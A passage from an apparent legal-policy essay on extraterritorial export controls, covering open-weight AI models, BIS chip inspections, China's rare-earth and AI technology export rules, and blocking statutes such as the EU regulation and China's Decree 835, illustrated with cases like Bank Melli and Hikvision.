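DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025 under a license that lets almost anyone use, change and redistribute them. Even if Italy removed the company's app, the model would remain on thousands of computers in Italy and elsewhere. Someone who runs a downloaded copy needs no account with DeepSeek and pays it nothing, so banks and app stores have few payments or services to block. A hosting site can delete its copy, but other sites may have their own. Pressure on a representative or an executive could affect only future releases.

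These copies did not necessarily defeat the Garante's order, because the Garante was concerned about personal data going to China, and a copy on a computer in Milan need not send any data there. Microsoft began offering R1 on its own cloud service the day before the order. An Italian company that used such a service, or ran the model itself, would be subject to the GDPR because it has a presence in Italy.

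Open weights are a greater problem when a regulator objects to what the model can do. If a model gave practical help with building a biological weapon, Italy could punish a university that ran it, but would struggle to find a private user with a copy at home and could do nothing about copies in other countries. Chips are easier to track because they are physical objects that an inspector can count.

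### Checking chips in another country

Under the *Lotus* judgment, American officials need Malaysia's consent even to check whether a data center there still has the chips it bought. The export license may require the buyer to allow inspections, but the buyer cannot consent on Malaysia's behalf.

BIS calls these inspections end-use checks. Some take place before it approves a license, to find out whether the buyer is a real business with a plausible need for the goods. In others, an officer visits the site after delivery, compares the equipment with the shipping records, and asks how the buyer is using it. In the mid-2020s BIS had about a dozen export control officers posted overseas, and a single officer in Singapore covered most of Southeast Asia as well as Australia. Together with embassy staff and agents visiting from the United States, these officers made roughly 1,000 to 1,500 checks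 a year across all controlled goods, including aircraft parts and machine tools.

China allows checks under a 2004 understanding with the United States. BIS must send a request to China's commerce ministry, which arranges the visit and sends its own officials along with the American officer. The ministry can therefore delay a check, and a company that expects one has time to prepare.

For about two years before October 2022, China allowed few or no checks. BIS then announced a policy for all countries that tied access to American goods to allowing checks. If a host government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would begin moving the company to its Unverified List, which makes suppliers take extra precautions and removes licensing exemptions. After another 60 days without a check, BIS would begin moving the company to the Entity List. China started allowing checks again, and by August 2023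 BIS had completed checks on dozens of Chinese companies and taken them off the Unverified List.

This is good evidence that a state can obtain consent by threatening to withhold something valuable. The leverage is weaker with a company that already has its chips and needs no more American goods, or one that BIS has already put on the Entity List. It also doesn't help BIS find chips smuggled into China, since neither the buyer nor the ministry has any reason to disclose where they are.

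Even in Singapore, which has offered to facilitate American checks, inspectors may miss the rentals that the November 2026 rule addresses. An officer can count 1,000 accelerators in a server room without learning that a company in Hangzhou is using them over the internet. To find that out, the officer needs customer contracts, payment records and usage logs, and someone who can tell whether the named customer is a front.

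Software could do part of the counting. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built an optional tool that estimates a chip's location partly from how long the chip takes to respond to a message. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 400 kilometers, so the chip is within 200 kilometers of the server. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, would need at least 38 milliseconds. The United States could require American chip designers to include such a tool without sending anyone abroad. A fast response would show that the chip was still near Singapore, but not who was renting it.

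## China's export controls on goods made in other countries

In October 2025 China adopted rules on rare earths that closely resemble the American rules on chips made abroad. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, several of which are used in the strong magnets inside electric motors, disk drives and chipmaking machines. China refines almost all of the heavier ones, such as dysprosium and terbium, so a magnet factory in Japan often depends on Chinese metal, much as a chip factory in Taiwan depends on American equipment.

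### From the 2020 law to Article 49

China's Export Control Law took effect in December 2020. It mainly covers exports from China, but Article 44 makes people and organizations abroad legally liable if they violate its controls and endanger China's national security or interests. Regulations that took effect on December 1, 2024 give this more substance for dual-use items, which have both civil and military uses. Under Article 49 of the regulations, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) may require foreigners to follow Chinese controls when they supply particular countries or buyers with:

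- specified dual-use items from China
- foreign-made items that contain them
- foreign-made items produced with specified Chinese technology

The American equivalents are the control of reexports, the de minimis rule and the foreign direct product rule.

Two days later, in Announcement 46, MOFCOM banned exports of dual-use items to American military users and, in principle, all exports to the United States of dual-use items related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials. It also warned that anyone in another country who passed such items on to American buyers would be liable. The warning applied only to goods from China, while the rules of October 2025 also covered goods made elsewhere.

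### What Announcement 61 requires

MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), usually called Announcement 61, requires anyone outside mainland China, including in Hong Kong and Taiwan, to get a Chinese permit before exporting certain items from one foreign country to another. The announcement covers every destination except China, whereas Article 49 refers to particular destinations.

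Under the content rule, a foreign-made item needs a permit if listed rare earths from China make up 0.1 percent or more of its value. The seven listed metals include dysprosium, terbium and samarium. The rule covers certain magnets, parts that contain them, and "targets", which are pieces of metal that chip factories use to deposit thin films on silicon.

A separate rule covers listed items made abroad with Chinese technology for mining, separating or smelting rare earths, making magnets, or recycling. It has no minimum value. In the Chinese text, the words "originating in China" describe the technology, although the English translation reads as if the items must also contain Chinese rare earths. Under the Chinese text, a magnet made entirely from Australian metal could need a permit if the factory used a Chinese process.

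MOFCOM refuses permits in principle for foreign military users, for military uses, and for companies on its control list or watch list, including subsidiaries in which a listed company holds 50 percent or more. It decides case by case on items for making logic chips at 14 nanometers or below, which include all the leading AI chips, on items for advanced memory chips, and on items for AI research with potential military uses. An AI laboratory could not easily predict whether it would get a permit, because such research is hard to distinguish from improving "potential military capabilities", for which the announcement says permits will in principle be refused.

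A company that passes on a controlled item must give the next recipient a notice stating what share of the item's value comes from controlled Chinese rare earths. The recipient must do the same for its customers. Without these notices, a manufacturer several steps down the supply chain would be unlikely to know that its product contained a few grams of Chinese dysprosium.

### A Japanese magnet in a machine for Korea

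For example, a Japanese company might make magnets with dysprosium from China. Each magnet sells for $60 and contains $6 worth of dysprosium. A second Japanese company puts ten of the magnets into a chip-testing machine and sells it to a customer in South Korea. The machine contains $60 worth of dysprosium, and whether it reaches the threshold depends on the machine's price.

| Sale | Share of Chinese rare earths | Chinese permit needed? |
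|---|---|---|
| One magnet, within Japan | $6 of $60, or 10% | No, but the seller must pass on a notice |
| One magnet, from Japan to Korea | $6 of $60, or 10% | Yes |
| A $40,000 machine, from Japan to Korea | $60 of $40,000, or 0.15% | Probably |
| An $80,000 machine, from Japan to Korea | $60 of $80,000, or 0.075% | No |

The cheaper machine is only probably controlled, because the list of controlled items mentions parts, components and modules but not complete machines. The template for the notice is broader and covers any product usable on its own once it passes 0.1 percent. The machine builder would have to ask Beijing for permission before shipping to Korea, and explain who was buying the machine and why, even if it had never bought anything from China. MOFCOM would decide case by case if the customer made advanced chips, and would normally refuse if the customer was the South Korean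 army.

Price is an odd way to judge danger here, because both machines contain the same magnets and the more expensive one may well be more useful to a chip factory.

### Where China copied and where it differed

| | American rules | Announcement 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Content threshold | Usually 25% of value, 10% for embargoed countries, none for some components | 0.1% of value |
| Technology link | Listed American technology, software or equipment based on it | Five kinds of Chinese rare-earth technology |
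| Affiliates | Companies at least half-owned by listed ones (suspended) | Subsidiaries at least half-owned by listed companies (suspended) |
| Sales within one foreign country | May need a license | Need a notice but no permit |
| Penalties | Civil fines of up to about $375,000 or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater; up to 20 years in prison for crimes; loss of American supplies | For larger illegal exports, fines of five to ten times their value under the 2020 law; loss of Chinese supplies |

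The structure clearly follows American export controls, but the Chinese content threshold is 250 times lower than the usual American one. Under a 25 percent rule, the $40,000 machine would need to contain $10,000 of controlled content before it was covered. A low threshold makes some sense for rare earths, since a few dollars' worth can be essential to an expensive machine, but it also extends the controls to a huge number of ordinary products.

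The American affiliate rule adds together the shares of several listed owners, so it covers a company in which two listed companies each own 30 percent. The Chinese text refers to a parent with 50 percent or more and does not mention adding shares together.

China has much less experience penalizing foreigners for breaking such rules. Announcement 61 does not set a penalty, and Article 44 of the 2020 law does not explain how MOFCOM would collect a fine from a Japanese company with no property in China. China could more easily cut off the company's supply of rare earths, which would probably hurt a magnet maker more than a fine would.

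### China's answer to the charge of long-arm jurisdiction

China's foreign ministry attacked American "long-arm jurisdiction" in 2023, and China has since adopted Decree 835 against foreign rules it considers improper. In Announcement 61, however, China claims a power over Japanese machines that is very similar to the one it condemns.

MOFCOM's spokesperson responded on October 12, 2025, that the American control list had more than 3,000 items and the Chinese one about 900, and again accused the United States of long-arm jurisdiction over chips and chipmaking equipment. When MOFCOM proposed new controls a year later, it told reporters that it was following "common international practice" and was not targeting any country, according to CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Five days later, the ministry again objected to American measures, according to Xinhua's *China firmly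 opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

These answers contain two defenses that are hard to reconcile. It is hard for China to condemn the American controls in principle if controls on foreign-made goods are common international practice, and it can object only to their reach. If the American controls are unlawful, China could call its own a response to them, and Article 48 of its Export Control Law allows reciprocal measures against a country that abuses export controls. But international law permits such countermeasures only against the state that committed the wrong. Japan did not write the American chip rules, so those rules cannot justify Chinese orders to a Japanese company.

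China therefore needs its own genuine connection, and it faces the same objections as the United States. On Ruys and Ryngaert's view, Chinese dysprosium inside a Japanese magnet has become part of a Japanese product. The notices in Announcement 61 are a little like the buyers' promises that Ruys and Ryngaert treat as an exception, but the recipient is only informed of China's requirements and has not agreed to anything.

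The protective principle supports China's controls about as much as it supports those of the United States. Missiles and fighter aircraft need heat-resistant magnets, so under Voetelink's broad reading of the principle, China could try to keep its materials and technology from foreign armed forces. That argument justifies refusing permits to military users fairly well, but it is a much weaker justification for requiring a permit for every chip tester that contains $60 worth of dysprosium.

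### The Affiliates Rule and the exchange of suspensions

China issued Announcement 61 nine days after BIS published its Affiliates Rule on September 30, 2025. Until then, a subsidiary of a company on the Entity List could generally buy controlled goods if BIS had not listed the subsidiary too. The Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, including thousands of firms that were not on any list.

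One of them was Nexperia, a Dutch maker of basic chips whose Chinese parent was on the Entity List. The Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia on the day BIS published the rule, but said it was acting for its own reasons. China then blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory, and carmakers in Europe began to run short of chips.

President Trump responded to Announcement 61 by threatening an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. He and President Xi then met in South Korea at the end of October. China suspended its October rules on November 7 and the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule on November 10, both until November 2026. Announcement 61's content and technology rules were not due to begin until December 1, 2025, so they have never applied to anyone. Its requirement for items of Chinese origin had been in force for about a month when China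 suspended it.

A summit in Washington in September 2026 produced only a short extension of the trade truce, according to CNA's *Five takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi in Washington* (2026). On November 9 both governments extended their suspensions to January 10, 2027. Neither cited security as a reason. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it had not considered public comments on the Affiliates Rule and would do so in future rulemaking. MOFCOM issued a short statement without details while it negotiated a longer trade deal, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

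*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained when the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Both sets of rules will return unless the governments act before January 10. The Japanese machine builder would then need its permit, although Japan had no part in the negotiations.

China has extended its suspension of the ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) adds that the ban on supplying American military users stays in force.

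China has also issued new orders to foreigners during the truce. On June 29, 2026, MOFCOM (2026) put 20 Japanese entities on its control list for helping to build up Japan's military strength, and forbade organizations and individuals outside China to provide them with dual-use items of Chinese origin. A trader in Singapore who sold Chinese gallium to one of them would break Chinese law. CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities* reports that MOFCOM listed 14 EU entities in July in response to the EU's listing of Chinese entities.

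These listings and the truce suggest that China uses its reach abroad partly as leverage in negotiations. The security concerns may still be real, but it is difficult to argue that China urgently needs to control 0.1 percent of a Japanese machine's value when it has postponed the rule twice for a trade deal.

### The draft controls on AI technology

On October 16, 2026, MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's catalog of technologies banned or restricted for export. In MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), or Announcement 48, the ministries relied on the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on technology trade, whereas Announcement 61 is based on the Export Control Law.

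The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code. It would also ban exports of the core technologies of large models trained on China's most sensitive data, and of AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defense or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Exports of other technologies, such as AI tools for finding software flaws, would need a license.

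Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese news magazine article, reports that a large model is restricted if it meets any one of three thresholds: at least 10^26 operations of computation, at least 2 trillion parameters (the model's weights), or a place among the world's ten most capable models. The American AI Diffusion Rule used the same computation threshold for model weights.

Technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers is exempt. Rong therefore expects little effect on Kimi K3 or the open version of Qwen3.8-Max, although both exceed 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the top ten, but its weights are also public. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is above the parameter threshold and closed, so it could not use the exemption.

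Baidu might need a license to supply ERNIE 5.0 to a bank in Jakarta, depending on where the model went. CCTV News quotes MOFCOM as saying the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. If the bank only sent questions to Baidu over the internet, Baidu would not be exporting technology. If Baidu installed the model on the bank's own servers, Baidu would need a license. If Baidu installed the model on a cloud it owned in Indonesia, it could get a license automatically.

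This is much narrower than the American order of June 2026, which treated every foreign use of Anthropic's two models as an export. MOFCOM also says that the controls don't cover products made with the listed technologies, so the draft has no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. Its legal basis is stronger because China would mostly be regulating Chinese companies and technology leaving China.

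The exemption for published work covers only technology that is already public, so a company publishing a restricted technology for the first time would still be exporting it. MOFCOM promises automatic licenses for open-source releases, granted more or less on filing. This licensing requirement is a light burden, but the government could later use it to stop a release.

Companies must already register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology to a foreigner, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign control. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered, according to a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster and cited in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

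The concern about foreign control follows a dispute over Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in 2025. That December, the American company Meta agreed to buy it for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. According to Rong, Chinese officials opened an investigation within two weeks, prohibited the purchase in April 2026 and ordered the parties to undo it. In August Manus announced that it was independent again. China stopped the sale largely because the technology came from China, although Manus was based in Singapore and Meta in California. The United States makes a similar argument about chips, though Manus had much closer ties to China than a Taiwanese factory with some American equipment has to the United States.

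### Whether imitation makes the rules lawful

Customary law depends on what states do and claim a right to do, so China's adoption of American methods could help to change it. China also claims a right to use these methods when it says that it follows common international practice. Its adoption of them matters more than another country's might, because China was their most persistent critic and has one of the world's largest economies. China will now find it harder to object to the American rule by arguing that a country's technology can never justify its control over products made abroad.

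But two states are not enough to establish a general practice, even if they are the two largest economies. The EU controls dual-use exports from its own territory and does not generally require a European license when a Korean company resells a product with European parts. American and European officials also objected to Announcement 61. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, called it a "global supply-chain power grab". Most of these complaints concerned the rule's effects on industry, not its legality, so they are weak legal evidence, but they do not show that other governments recognize a power to control foreign-made goods.

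There is also less state practice than the texts suggest. A published rule counts as state practice, but the parts of Announcement 61 that most resemble the American rules on foreign-made goods have never been in force. Agreement is more plausible on a narrower power, since each country now forbids foreigners to pass certain goods originating in its own territory to listed buyers. However, the companies affected by this narrower power are often in countries that have not accepted it.

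China's imitation of the American rule has so far made control over foreign-made goods more common, but not clearly more lawful. Governments that tolerate the American rule because they share its aims have a reason to be careful about endorsing such control in general. A Dutch chipmaking machine bound for a Chinese-owned factory in Malaysia could need a license from the United States because of its American technology and a permit from China because of its magnets. If every country with an essential material or technology claimed the same right, the Netherlands could approve a sale and still have to wait for several other governments to agree.

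## Laws that forbid compliance with another state's rules

A blocking statute forbids people and companies to comply with specified foreign laws, and often lets those harmed by such compliance sue. This is a harder problem for a company than needing permits from two governments, because it cannot obey both. Britain passed a blocking statute in 1980 and used it against the American pipeline controls. The EU and China have since built larger systems.

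Suppose the United States threatens to penalize a German bank under American sanctions law for financing a hotel in Cuba. A typical blocking statute forbids the bank to cancel the loan because of that threat. It also stops German courts from recognizing or enforcing an American judgment based on the sanctions law. Anyone who suffers losses because of the sanctions law can claim compensation from whoever caused them. The bank can apply for an exemption if disobeying the United States would seriously harm it.

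A blocking statute can forbid a bank from refusing a loan to a hotel because of another state's rules, but the bank may still refuse because it thinks the hotel will fail. Disputes over these statutes are therefore often about a company's motive, which is hard to prove.

### The EU's closed list

The EU adopted Regulation 2271/96 in November 1996, mainly to counter American laws on Cuba and Iran. It blocks only the laws listed in its annex. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the European Commission updated the annex in 2018, when the United States reimposed secondary sanctions on Iran. The 2018 annex lists six American statutes and two sets of regulations, all about Cuba or Iran.

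The annex to the EU's blocking statute lists neither the Export Administration Regulations nor the Export Control Reform Act, so a Dutch company that refuses to sell a machine to a Chinese chipmaker because of the foreign direct product rule does not violate the statute. The closest thing to an export control in the annex is a provision in the US sanctions regulations on Iran that forbids foreigners to reexport certain controlled American goods to that country. The Commission can add laws to the annex, but adding the chip rules would forbid European companies to follow controls whose aims the Dutch government partly shares.

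The regulation binds companies incorporated in the EU, including the European subsidiaries of American groups, and people doing business there. They must tell the Commission within 30 days if a listed law affects their interests. Member states set the penalties, and the Commission can exempt a company if disobeying the American law would seriously damage the company's interests or the EU's. A company may recover its losses by having a court seize the European assets of whoever caused them, but the US government, the most obvious defendant, is usually immune.

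### Bank Melli's telephone lines

The EU's Court of Justice gave the leading judgment, *Bank Melli Iran v. Telekom Deutschland*, in December 2021. The Hamburg branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank, needed Telekom's telephone and internet lines to operate. On November 5, 2018, the United States put the bank on its main sanctions list. Eleven days later, Telekom gave notice ending all the branch's contracts immediately. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States.

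A Hamburg court ordered Telekom to keep Bank Melli's lines open for the normal notice period. Telekom then gave ordinary notice without stating a reason, as German law allowed. Bank Melli argued that the reason was still the American sanctions.

The Court of Justice held that the ban applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to do anything. A company may end a contract without giving reasons, but if the evidence suggests at first sight that the company was obeying a listed law, it must prove that it had another reason. This helps the customer, who can't see the company's internal emails.

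The judges then limited the remedy by allowing a national court to declare the termination void only if the consequences for the company are proportionate. The court must weigh the customer's interest in the contract against the losses the company would probably suffer, and consider whether the company applied for an exemption. The company therefore has a better argument for giving in to the American threat when that threat is more severe. This is reasonable for a company caught between two governments, but it weakens the statute most where the foreign pressure is greatest.

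### Why European companies left Iran anyway

The updated annex took effect on August 7, 2018, the day the first American sanctions returned. The French oil company Total had already announced that it would leave a large Iranian gas project unless Washington gave it a waiver. American banks took part in more than 90 percent of Total's financing, so no European penalty was likely to outweigh the risk of losing them. Maersk, Siemens and other large companies also cut back or stopped their Iranian business. The EU's trade in goods with Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019.

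Even the European Investment Bank, which the EU's member states own, resisted lending in Iran because it raised money on American markets. France, Germany and Britain set up INSTEX, a company to settle trade with Iran without dollars. It completed one transaction, for medical goods, before its owners closed it in 2023.

The trade figures show that the statute's ban on compliance could not keep large companies in Iran. Some smaller companies with no American business may have stayed because of the statute, but the figures do not show what would have happened without it.

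An Austrian case ended better. In 2007 the bank BAWAG closed the accounts of about 100 Cuban customers while an American fund was buying it. Austria opened proceedings under the EU regulation. BAWAG then got American permission to keep the customers and reopened the accounts, and Austria dropped the case. The regulation worked because the American government was willing to exempt a few ordinary bank accounts.

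### When American courts excuse a violation

A company facing an American penalty can raise the foreign-compulsion defense, arguing that another government forced it to break American law. Under the Restatement (Fourth), a court may excuse the violation or reduce the penalty if the company would probably have suffered severe sanctions for disobeying the foreign law and if it tried in good faith to avoid the conflict.

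The defense of foreign compulsion has worked for companies under direct orders from a government. In 1970 a federal judge in Delaware rejected a boycott claim against oil companies because Venezuela had forbidden them to supply the plaintiff. In 2021 an appeals court in New York threw out a $147 million judgment against Chinese vitamin C exporters after finding that Chinese law had required them to fix prices. That court relied on the related ground of comity.

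A blocking statute gives a company little help if another state prosecutes it. In *United States v. Brodie* (2001), prosecutors charged executives of Purolite, a maker of water-treatment resins, over sales to Cuba. The defendants pointed to Canadian, British and EU laws against obeying the American embargo. The judge replied that those laws did not require anyone to sell to Cuba, so the executives could have declined the sales for a reason other than the embargo.

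Because these laws depend on the company's motive, they hurt it in both countries. The company breaks the law at home if it refuses a sale because of a US rule, but it has no excuse in the United States for making the sale, because it could have refused for a different reason. A government that wants to give its companies a good defense has to order them to perform the contract, as France did when it requisitioned Dresser's compressors.

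### China's rules from 2021 to Decree 835

In January 2021, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued rules against foreign laws that improperly stop Chinese companies from trading with third countries. The rules have no fixed list of the foreign laws they cover. If the United States forbids a Chinese refinery to buy Iranian oil, for example, MOFCOM can issue a prohibition order that bars people in China from complying with the American ban. Companies can ask for an exemption from the order.

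China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, passed in June 2021, lets the government freeze assets, refuse visas and ban transactions in response to discriminatory foreign measures. Article 12 forbids any organization or individual to implement or help implement such measures against Chinese citizens or organizations. Victims can sue without a prior order from the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM).

The State Council, China's cabinet, added two decrees in April 2026. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) finds that they mostly organize and extend tools developed since 2020. Decree 834, published on April 7, allows countermeasures against conduct that threatens China's supply chains, including some foreign companies' decisions to stop buying from or selling to Chinese partners. Decree 835 concerns foreign states' improper extraterritorial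 jurisdiction in general. Sources date it to either April 7, when Premier Li Qiang signed it, or April 13, when it was published and took effect.

Under Decree 835, the Ministry of Justice decides whether a foreign measure is improper. Officials must consider whether the measure violates international law, whether the foreign state has an appropriate link to the conduct, and whether the measure harms China or its citizens (Xinhua, *Regulations on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction*, 2026). The second factor resembles customary law's requirement of a genuine connection. But the decree also lets officials consider other factors, which gives them wide discretion.

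Once the ministry announces such a finding, nobody may carry out the foreign measure. CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), a commentary by two Chinese lawyers, explains that a company that does so anyway risks a lawsuit, but faces administrative penalties only if it also violates an order addressed to it individually. These penalties include fines, limits on trade with China and restrictions on travel or data transfers.

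The decree also creates a Malicious Entity List for foreigners who promote or take part in improper measures. The two lawyers expect it to be used mainly against politicians, think tanks and advisers, but the wording is broad enough to cover companies.

A company can ask the ministry for permission to obey the foreign rule, but as worded, the exemption is available only to Chinese citizens and organizations. A Singaporean company could therefore fall under the ban without the right to request an exemption.

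### The first uses, in May 2026

On May 2 MOFCOM issued its first prohibition order under the 2021 rules. The order told Chinese citizens and organizations not to recognize, enforce or comply with US sanctions imposed on five Chinese refineries, including Hengli Petrochemical in Dalian, for allegedly buying Iranian oil. On May 15 the Ministry of Justice made its first finding under Decree 835, against the European Commission's investigation of subsidies to the scanner maker Nuctech.

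| | Refineries, May 2 | Nuctech, May 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign measure | American sanctions over Iranian oil | The EU's demands for information held in China |
| Legal basis | MOFCOM's rules of January 2021 | Decree 835 |
| Who must obey | Chinese people and companies, including foreign groups' Chinese subsidiaries, and foreigners in China | Everyone in China, and arguably people and companies abroad |

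It is unclear whether the Nuctech ban applies outside China, because the announcement forbids any organization or individual to assist. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) suggests that it may, and Han Kun (2026), a Chinese law firm, reads the decree itself as covering organizations inside or outside China. Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China's Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026), however, describes the ban as binding only those within China.

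The wider reading fits the text better, but the narrower one has a much better basis in international law. The Commission had reportedly required Chinese banks to hand over extensive records located in China, and China can regulate what banks do with records on its territory. If the ban also covered Nuctech's staff in Rotterdam, China would be ordering them to defy the EU authorities where they work. Debevoise doubts that an EU request made to someone in Europe would count as improper under the decree's criteria.

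The ministry used Decree 835 again in August, against an EU subsidy investigation involving the online retailer JD.com, according to China Money Network's *China Decrees Put American Companies at Greater Risk, U.S. Warns* (2026). Neither finding concerned American chip controls.

### Hikvision's cameras in Panama

Chinese courts have dealt with American export controls. In October 2022 a Hong Kong subsidiary of Hikvision, the Chinese surveillance camera maker, hired the Singaporean shipping line Ocean Network Express to carry equipment from Shanghai to Panama. The subsidiary's parent company in Hangzhou, which made the equipment, was on the US Entity List.

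The court's published judgment does not name the companies. Morrison Foerster's *China's Court Takes Expansive View in Applying the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law* (2026) identifies them and reconstructs the dispute from public sources. Some other accounts say the Hong Kong subsidiary was itself on a sanctions list, but Morrison Foerster finds that it was not under US export controls at the time.

While the cargo was at sea, the subsidiary told the shipping line that American controls did not apply to it. After the goods reached Panama in November, the line asked who the final recipients were. The subsidiary said that some of the goods were going to Venezuela and Nicaragua but refused to give more details. Under its compliance program, the line rated the shipment high-risk because of the Entity List and those two destinations.

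The line had also refused to issue a bill of lading, the document a buyer normally needs to collect cargo. The Shanghai Maritime Court ordered it to issue one. The line complied but sent the goods back to Shanghai in June 2023. The subsidiary refused to accept them and sued in October for their full value.

Three clauses in the bill of lading favored the shipping line. They applied Singapore law to the contract, required disputes to be heard in the Singapore High Court, and allowed the line to return cargo if carrying it involved risks or adverse consequences.

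The line could not rely on any of the clauses. The court held that the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law is mandatory, so it applies whatever law the parties choose. Returning the goods out of fear of American penalties amounted to helping implement a discriminatory measure, which Article 12 forbids. It did not matter that the listed parent was neither a plaintiff nor a party to the contract, because the line had acted in response to the American controls on the parent.

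The court ordered the shipping line to pay the cargo's full value, 4.99 million yuan (about $700,000), plus interest. It dismissed the line's counterclaim for container charges, and neither side appealed, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

The award was no larger than an ordinary claim for lost cargo might have produced. The law mainly prevented the line from using compliance with foreign sanctions as a defence. The court had other reasons for rejecting the Singapore clauses. It found that the parties had never negotiated the standard terms and that China had the closest connection to the dispute, so the shipper might have won without the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. But the Supreme People's Court published the judgment as a model case in June 2026 and endorsed its interpretation of that law. Squire Patton Boggs' *China's first court decision rejecting compliance with foreign sanctions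 as a defence* points out that lower courts generally follow such cases even though they are not binding.

The case may not have involved a true conflict of laws, because the Entity List restricts supplying controlled goods to Hikvision, and the shipping line was carrying Hikvision's products to other buyers. Squire Patton Boggs suggests that the line may have done more than American law required. The line had a better reason for caution in the undisclosed customers in Venezuela and Nicaragua, but it still lost. The judgment offers little reassurance even to a company that refuses customers only when the law clearly requires it, because the court did not accept compliance with American law as an excuse.

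### A cloud operator in Singapore

Suppose a cloud company in Singapore rents 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a company in Hangzhou for $2 per chip-hour. The contract has two years left when the American rule on remote access takes effect. The contract is governed by Singapore law, sends disputes to Singapore's courts, and lets the cloud company end the service if a foreign export control forbids it. The rental is above the American threshold, so the cloud company needs a license.

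If the operator switches the chips off and the customer sues in China, *Hikvision* suggests that the operator could not rely on the choice of Singapore law or the termination clause. The operator would admit that it acted because of the American rule, and the clause itself would be evidence of that motive. It could argue that the rule is not aimed specifically at China because it also covers other countries under American arms embargoes. A Chinese court would probably reject this argument because BIS has so openly directed the rule at Chinese access to chips.

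The cloud operator's better argument is that a Chinese court lacks jurisdiction. In *Hikvision*, the goods left from Shanghai and the shipping line's Chinese affiliate had accepted the booking. The cloud operator's servers are in Singapore, and it may have no office in China. But the customer uses the service from Hangzhou and suffers the loss there, which a Chinese court could treat as a sufficient link.

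If replacement chips cost the customer $2.50 per hour, its extra cost over two years is:

1,000 chips × 17,520 hours × $0.50 = $8.76 million

The operator could reduce that claim by keeping 757 chips running, just under the threshold, and switching off 243. The extra cost would then be about $2.1 million. This works only if the operator has no other Chinese customers, because the American rule adds together the computing power of all such customers.

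| Choice | Cost under American rules | Cost under Chinese law |
|---|---|---|
| End the service | None | A claim of about $8.8 million |
| Keep 757 chips running | None | A claim of about $2.1 million |
| Apply for a license | Delay and possible refusal, with no service after February 17, 2027, unless BIS approves | Possible objections to giving BIS information about the customer |
| Continue without a license | Loss of chip supplies, and perhaps a place on the Entity List | None |

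The customer would also have to collect the money. If the operator has a bank account or subsidiary in China, a Chinese court can act against it. If not, the customer would have to ask a Singapore court to enforce the Chinese judgment as a private debt, and the contract's choice of Singapore courts would make that harder.

For an operator without Chinese assets, ending the service is safer. Even an operator with a Chinese subsidiary would probably rather risk $8.8 million than its future supply of Nvidia chips. It would have a stronger reason to disobey Washington if China threatened its whole Chinese business, as Decree 835 allows.

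Decree 835 may not apply first. Article 19 sends disputes about trade between Chinese companies and third countries to the older MOFCOM rules, and a contract between a Hangzhou customer and a Singapore operator fits that description. An order under those rules binds people in China, not an operator in Singapore, so the customer's lawsuit under Article 12 is a more immediate risk to the operator than a penalty from a Chinese ministry.

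A Chinese order addressed directly to the operator would help it show BIS that it faced severe penalties for ending the service. That evidence would support both a license application and a foreign-compulsion defense. The possibility of a lawsuit is weaker evidence, because the operator can obey the American rule and pay damages.

### A license to pay

A company can sometimes satisfy both governments, as an earlier dispute shows. In 2023 a Chinese marine engineering company agreed to build equipment for a foreign company's ship. The United States sanctioned the Chinese company in June 2024, and the foreign company withheld the last $11.86 million. The Nanjing Maritime Court seized the ship in September, before the Chinese company sued under Article 12, according to the official case summary, *某海洋工程公司与S设备公司侵权责任纠纷案* (人民法院案例库, 2026).

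The contract provided for arbitration in Singapore, but the court took the case. The customer then obtained an American license to pay security to the court rather than to the sanctioned company, according to Morrison Foerster. The parties settled in November, and the Chinese company recovered the full amount, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

The ship gave the court real power over the customer, whereas a cloud operator's chips stay in Singapore. The settlement also depended on American officials, who could have refused the license. As with BAWAG, the blocking law worked because it gave the company a strong reason to ask them for permission, which they granted.

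### What the American warning adds

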